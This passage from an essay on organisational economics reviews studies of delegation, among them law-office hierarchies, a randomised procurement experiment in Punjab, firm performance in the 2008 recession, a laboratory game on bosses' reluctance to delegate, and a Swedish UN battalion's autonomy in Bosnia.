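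That is what Williamson would expect if competition eventually pushed every firm into the structure that suited it. But the same pattern could appear if structure had no effect. Suppose half the firms in an industry are well run and earn 12%, and the rest earn 10%, whatever their structure. If 80% of the well-run firms and only 20% of the others adopt divisions early, firms with divisions will earn 11.6% on average and firms without them 10.4%. Once 90% of both groups have adopted divisions, the gap will disappear.

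Firms may also adopt a structure because their rivals have it. In *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* (2000), the sociologist Neil Fligstein found that firms tended to adopt the form when they had several product lines, as Chandler had argued, but also when other firms in their industry had already adopted it. Some of these imitators probably had little need for divisions, so the average benefit across all adopters would understate the benefit to firms that did need them.

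A more basic weakness is that profit doesn't measure delegation. A company can draw divisions on its organisation chart while head office keeps making the decisions, so that division heads have formal authority but little real authority. Even if the divisions decide for themselves, higher profits could come from their better decisions or from better planning at head office. These tests can therefore support the view that the structure raises profits without showing that it gave anyone more authority to make decisions.

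### What a partner gains from associates

In law offices, associates handle routine work and take harder problems to a partner, much as workers do in Garicano's model of firms. In *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) used data on 9,283 American law offices from the 1992 census of services to estimate how much this arrangement adds to lawyers' output.

The census recorded each office's revenue, its numbers of partners and associates, and the associates' pay. It couldn't record what the partners would have produced without associates, so Garicano and Hubbard inferred this from how many associates they hired. In their model, a partner who would produce *v* alone produces

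*v(n + 1)ᶿ*

with *n* associates. The exponent *θ* measures how much of the extra working time survives the cost of coordinating people. If it is 1, nothing is lost, and if it is 0, associates add nothing.

A partner who maximises earnings will keep hiring associates until the next one would cost as much as they bring in. In this model, an extra associate brings in *θ* times the office's revenue per lawyer, so *θ* equals the cost of an extra associate divided by revenue per lawyer. Garicano and Hubbard could estimate both from the data. They estimated *θ* at about 0.71 for a small general practice, 0.87 for specialists in corporate law and 0.50 for lawyers who bring negligence claims, which suggests that corporate work is much easier to share.

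With a *θ* of 0.71, a first associate multiplies a partner's output by 2⁰·⁷¹, or 1.64. Suppose a partner would bring in $200,000 alone and an associate $60,000, for a total of $260,000. Working together, they bring in about $327,000, or 26% more, because the partner's knowledge now applies to both people's cases.

Garicano and Hubbard repeated this calculation for every office, including those with no associates. Revenue per lawyer averaged $227,000, and they estimate that it would have been at most $175,000 if partners and associates had not divided the work by difficulty. On that basis, hierarchy raises lawyers' output by at least 30%. With no coordination costs, revenue per lawyer would have reached about $280,000, so the lawyers were getting roughly half of the possible benefit.

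They call 30% a lower bound because they probably underestimated the extra cost of better associates. Even if the wage premium for supporting a larger team were ten times their estimate, the benefit would rise only to 40%. But the calculation assumes that every client stays with the same office. If hierarchies disappeared, clients would have more reason to take easy cases to junior lawyers and hard ones to experts. This would recover some of the lost output, so the loss from abolishing hierarchy could be less than 30%. The estimate also assumes that partners choose the most profitable number of associates, which many may not do.

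This study comes closest of the statistical studies to measuring scope, because it estimates how far a partner's knowledge reaches through other people. In an earlier paper, *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* (2004), Garicano and Hubbard found that in larger markets, lawyers specialised more, more of them worked in hierarchies, and each partner had more associates. These findings are also consistent with experts delegating common problems so they can concentrate on rare ones. Neither paper measures whether partners also planned further ahead.

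### Purchasing officers in Pakistan

An experiment can avoid the problem that well-run organisations may simply delegate more. The best one took place in Punjab, Pakistan, where every government office has a procurement officer who buys its supplies. The Accountant General's office has to approve each purchase before the officer can pay the supplier, and its staff can hold up a payment for months by asking for more documents.

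Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, randomly divided about 600 of these officers into four groups. The first group got more autonomy. Each officer in it received 100,000 rupees in cash (about $1,000) to spend without prior approval, and the government gave the monitors a fixed list of the documents they could demand for other purchases. Officers in the second group could win bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. The third group got both the extra autonomy and the chance to win bonuses, and the fourth, a control group, got neither.

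The researchers compared prices across more than 20,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, such as printing paper, accounting for quality. Autonomy lowered prices by about 9%, with no sign that officers were buying worse goods. Prices were about 3% lower with bonuses alone, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The benefits of autonomy depended on how much the monitor delayed purchases. Government budgets in Punjab expire at the end of June, so Bandiera and colleagues identified obstructive monitors by the share of purchases they left until June to approve. Autonomy made no difference to prices where this share was below 22%, but lowered them by up to 20% where it was highest. Bonuses lowered prices by about 6% under prompt monitors but had no effect under the slowest ones, since officers can't do much about the price if someone else is holding up the payment.

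Bandiera and colleagues explain this with a model in which officers and monitors may each serve the public or themselves. These are the prices they use to illustrate it, where 100 is the lowest price a supplier would accept:

| Officer | Monitor | Price with the monitor's approval | Price without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-spirited | Public-spirited | 100 | 100 |
| Public-spirited | Self-serving | 135 | 100 |
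| Self-serving | Public-spirited | 113 | 123 |
| Self-serving | Self-serving | 138 | 123 |

If half the officers are self-serving, removing the monitor lowers the average price from 121.5 to 111.5 when half the monitors are also self-serving, but raises it from 109.5 to 111.5 when only a tenth are. Monitoring a delegate therefore helps only if the monitor is sufficiently more trustworthy than the delegate. Aghion and Tirole's model has no such monitor, because the boss overrules the delegate herself and bears the consequences of a bad decision.

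The evidence for the average effect of autonomy is strong because the researchers assigned autonomy at random. The evidence about monitors is somewhat weaker because Bandiera and colleagues decided to compare them only after the experiment had begun. Still, the number of long delays fell mainly among officers who faced slow monitors, as we would expect if their explanation is right.

Faster payment alone can't account for the lower prices. The cash covered about a tenth of an average officer's budget. Even if it let officers avoid six-month payment delays, it would explain the whole saving only if suppliers had been charging 242% annual interest for late payment. Officers with autonomy also spent 16% more time on procurement. This increase was concentrated among those with slow monitors, and the researchers estimate that it explains most of the price reduction in that group.

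The experiment shows that delegated work can improve when officers have more freedom, partly because they put in more effort. It doesn't show what happened higher up the hierarchy, because Bandiera and colleagues asked officers how they spent their time but didn't ask the monitors or heads of department. Asking them could have shown whether the monitors used the time they saved to examine larger purchases or just had less to do.

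### Civil servants and plant managers

Public servants elsewhere also seem to do better with more freedom. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with a survey of managers in the organisations responsible. Organisations that gave their staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2018) later found the same pattern across 3,600 projects in Ghana.

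Neither study assigned autonomy at random. A minister may give more freedom to a department that already works well, or send inspectors to one whose projects are failing. Such choices would make autonomy look helpful and monitoring look harmful even if neither had any effect. The experiment in Punjab makes it more plausible that autonomy has a real effect, but civil servants who build a road or a clinic have much more to decide than officers who buy paper. The Punjab result also came from removing a particular kind of monitor, so it doesn't show that departments should monitor less in general.

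Aghion and colleagues used the recession of 2008–09 to revisit the argument at Du Pont. A crisis might favour firms run from headquarters, because local managers are likely to resist closures and job cuts, or firms that delegate, because local knowledge becomes more valuable when conditions change fast.

Before the recession began, researchers had measured how much firms delegated. In ten countries, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission, and who decided on new products, marketing and hiring. The interviewers didn't know how well the firms were performing, and the managers didn't know that anyone was scoring their answers. The researchers also had a similar survey of manufacturing plants in the United States.

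In the international survey, firms that delegated more lost 8.2% of their sales a year in industries whose exports fell during the recession, while more centralised firms lost 11.8%. In other industries there was almost no difference. The gap among the American plants was 3.5 percentage points, close to the survey's 3.6.

The advantage was largest where firms were dropping old products and introducing new ones fastest, which supports the explanation based on local knowledge. Firms that delegated hadn't grown faster before the recession, and the gap had closed after about five years. In the American data, centralised plants in the worst-hit industries were growing faster by 2012, so they may have regained some of what they had lost.

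Firms that delegate might also have had some other strength that helped them in a crisis. Aghion and colleagues addressed this partly by comparing plants that belonged to the same company but had different amounts of freedom. The comparison rules out explanations that apply to a whole company, such as healthier finances, but it does less to rule out the possibility that headquarters gave more freedom to its best plants.

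Sales and profits measure the whole firm's performance, so they could improve because plant managers made better decisions or because headquarters had more time for strategy. The importance of turbulence suggests that most of the benefit came from the plants. If so, the recession study supports delegation as a way to use local knowledge, but provides little evidence about whether it gave headquarters more time.

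### Why bosses hold on to decisions

Bosses delegate less than we might expect if delegation is often beneficial. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied this reluctance in *The Lure of Authority*, using a laboratory game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. One player, the boss, could keep the right to choose a project or give that right to a subordinate. Each player then paid for a level of effort between 0 and 100, which was their percentage chance of finding out what the projects were worth.

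The bosses delegated in only about 40% of the cases where it would have raised their expected earnings. Most of them expected their subordinates to put in enough effort to make delegation worthwhile, but still made the decision themselves.

Fehr and colleagues think that a dislike of being overruled is an important reason bosses are reluctant to delegate. In their game, when a boss delegated and the subordinate chose his own favourite project, the boss earned the same whether or not she had found out about a better one. But bosses who had known about the better project and watched the subordinate reject it were less likely to delegate in the next round. Bosses also delegated more in a version of the game where they never learned what the projects were worth, and so had nothing to be overruled about, even though delegation was less profitable there.

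Keeping control had further drawbacks. Players who held the right to decide put in more effort than was profitable. Depending on the version, between 30% and 50% of players without that right made no effort, although a small effort cost little and was almost always worthwhile. A boss who keeps a decision may then see an idle subordinate and conclude that she was right not to trust him.

A laboratory game leaves out careers, reputations and long working relationships, all of which could make real managers more or less willing to delegate. It also leaves out a good reason for caution, which is that a manager may have to answer for a subordinate's mistake. The experiment does show that people sometimes keep control to their own disadvantage even without any of these reasons, so it is risky to assume that an organisation delegates as much as would be useful. Garicano and Hubbard's estimate depends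 on that kind of assumption, since partners who dislike sharing work would hire too few associates.

### Mission command in Bosnia

Some armies try to overcome this reluctance with a doctrine called mission command. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. The case for this is strongest when communications are unreliable and the situation changes faster than orders can arrive.

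In *Trigger-Happy, Autonomous, and Disobedient* (2017), the political scientist Tony Ingesson describes what delegation can achieve and the problems it can cause. He studies Nordbat 2, a mainly Swedish battalion with Danish and Norwegian troops that joined the United Nations force in Bosnia in late 1993. Sweden had prepared its army for an invasion in which units might be cut off from headquarters, so its officers had learned to act without waiting for instructions. In Bosnia they came under a UN command that wanted close control over the use of force.

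The battalion's first commander, Colonel Ulf Henricsson, told his troops that their aim was to protect civilians. They came to understand that they could bend or break other rules to do it. In one confrontation, they refused to hand over Muslim nurses to Croat soldiers and prepared to fight. The battalion also returned fire far more readily than most UN units and became known for it.

Junior officers could respond to events like these in minutes, whereas a request to UN headquarters might have taken hours, during which the civilians they protected could have died. Ingesson's account is therefore good evidence that mission command can work in the conditions it was designed for.

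But Henricsson treated his own superiors the same way. He disregarded orders he thought were wrong, and when the Swedish government tried to restrain him, he had his radio operators pretend the connection was down until he had finished. The government had largely lost control of its battalion. It was answerable for Swedish soldiers' lives and for Sweden's part in the war, but it couldn't weigh the risks of a decision it learned of only afterwards.

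Leeson had also controlled what his superiors at Barings could find out, but he did it to hide his losses. Henricsson's case is harder to judge because many people would share his aim. His superiors disagreed with him about how much risk to accept for it, and the UN's instructions gave him several aims that were hard to reconcile. In practice he chose the battalion's reference value himself. A more obedient officer would have left that choice to his superiors, but some of the people the battalion protected might then have died.

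As with Chandler's companies, this is one case that became famous because of how it turned out. Another battalion with the same freedom and a worse commander could have started a battle it couldn't win, or used its independence to avoid danger. A fairer test would compare many units with different amounts of freedom, and count civilians harmed, soldiers lost and orders ignored in each. It would also record what headquarters did while the units managed on their own. Ingesson's account is mostly about the battalion, so it shows much more clearly how delegation helped soldiers on the ground than whether it left their superiors free to deal with the wider war.
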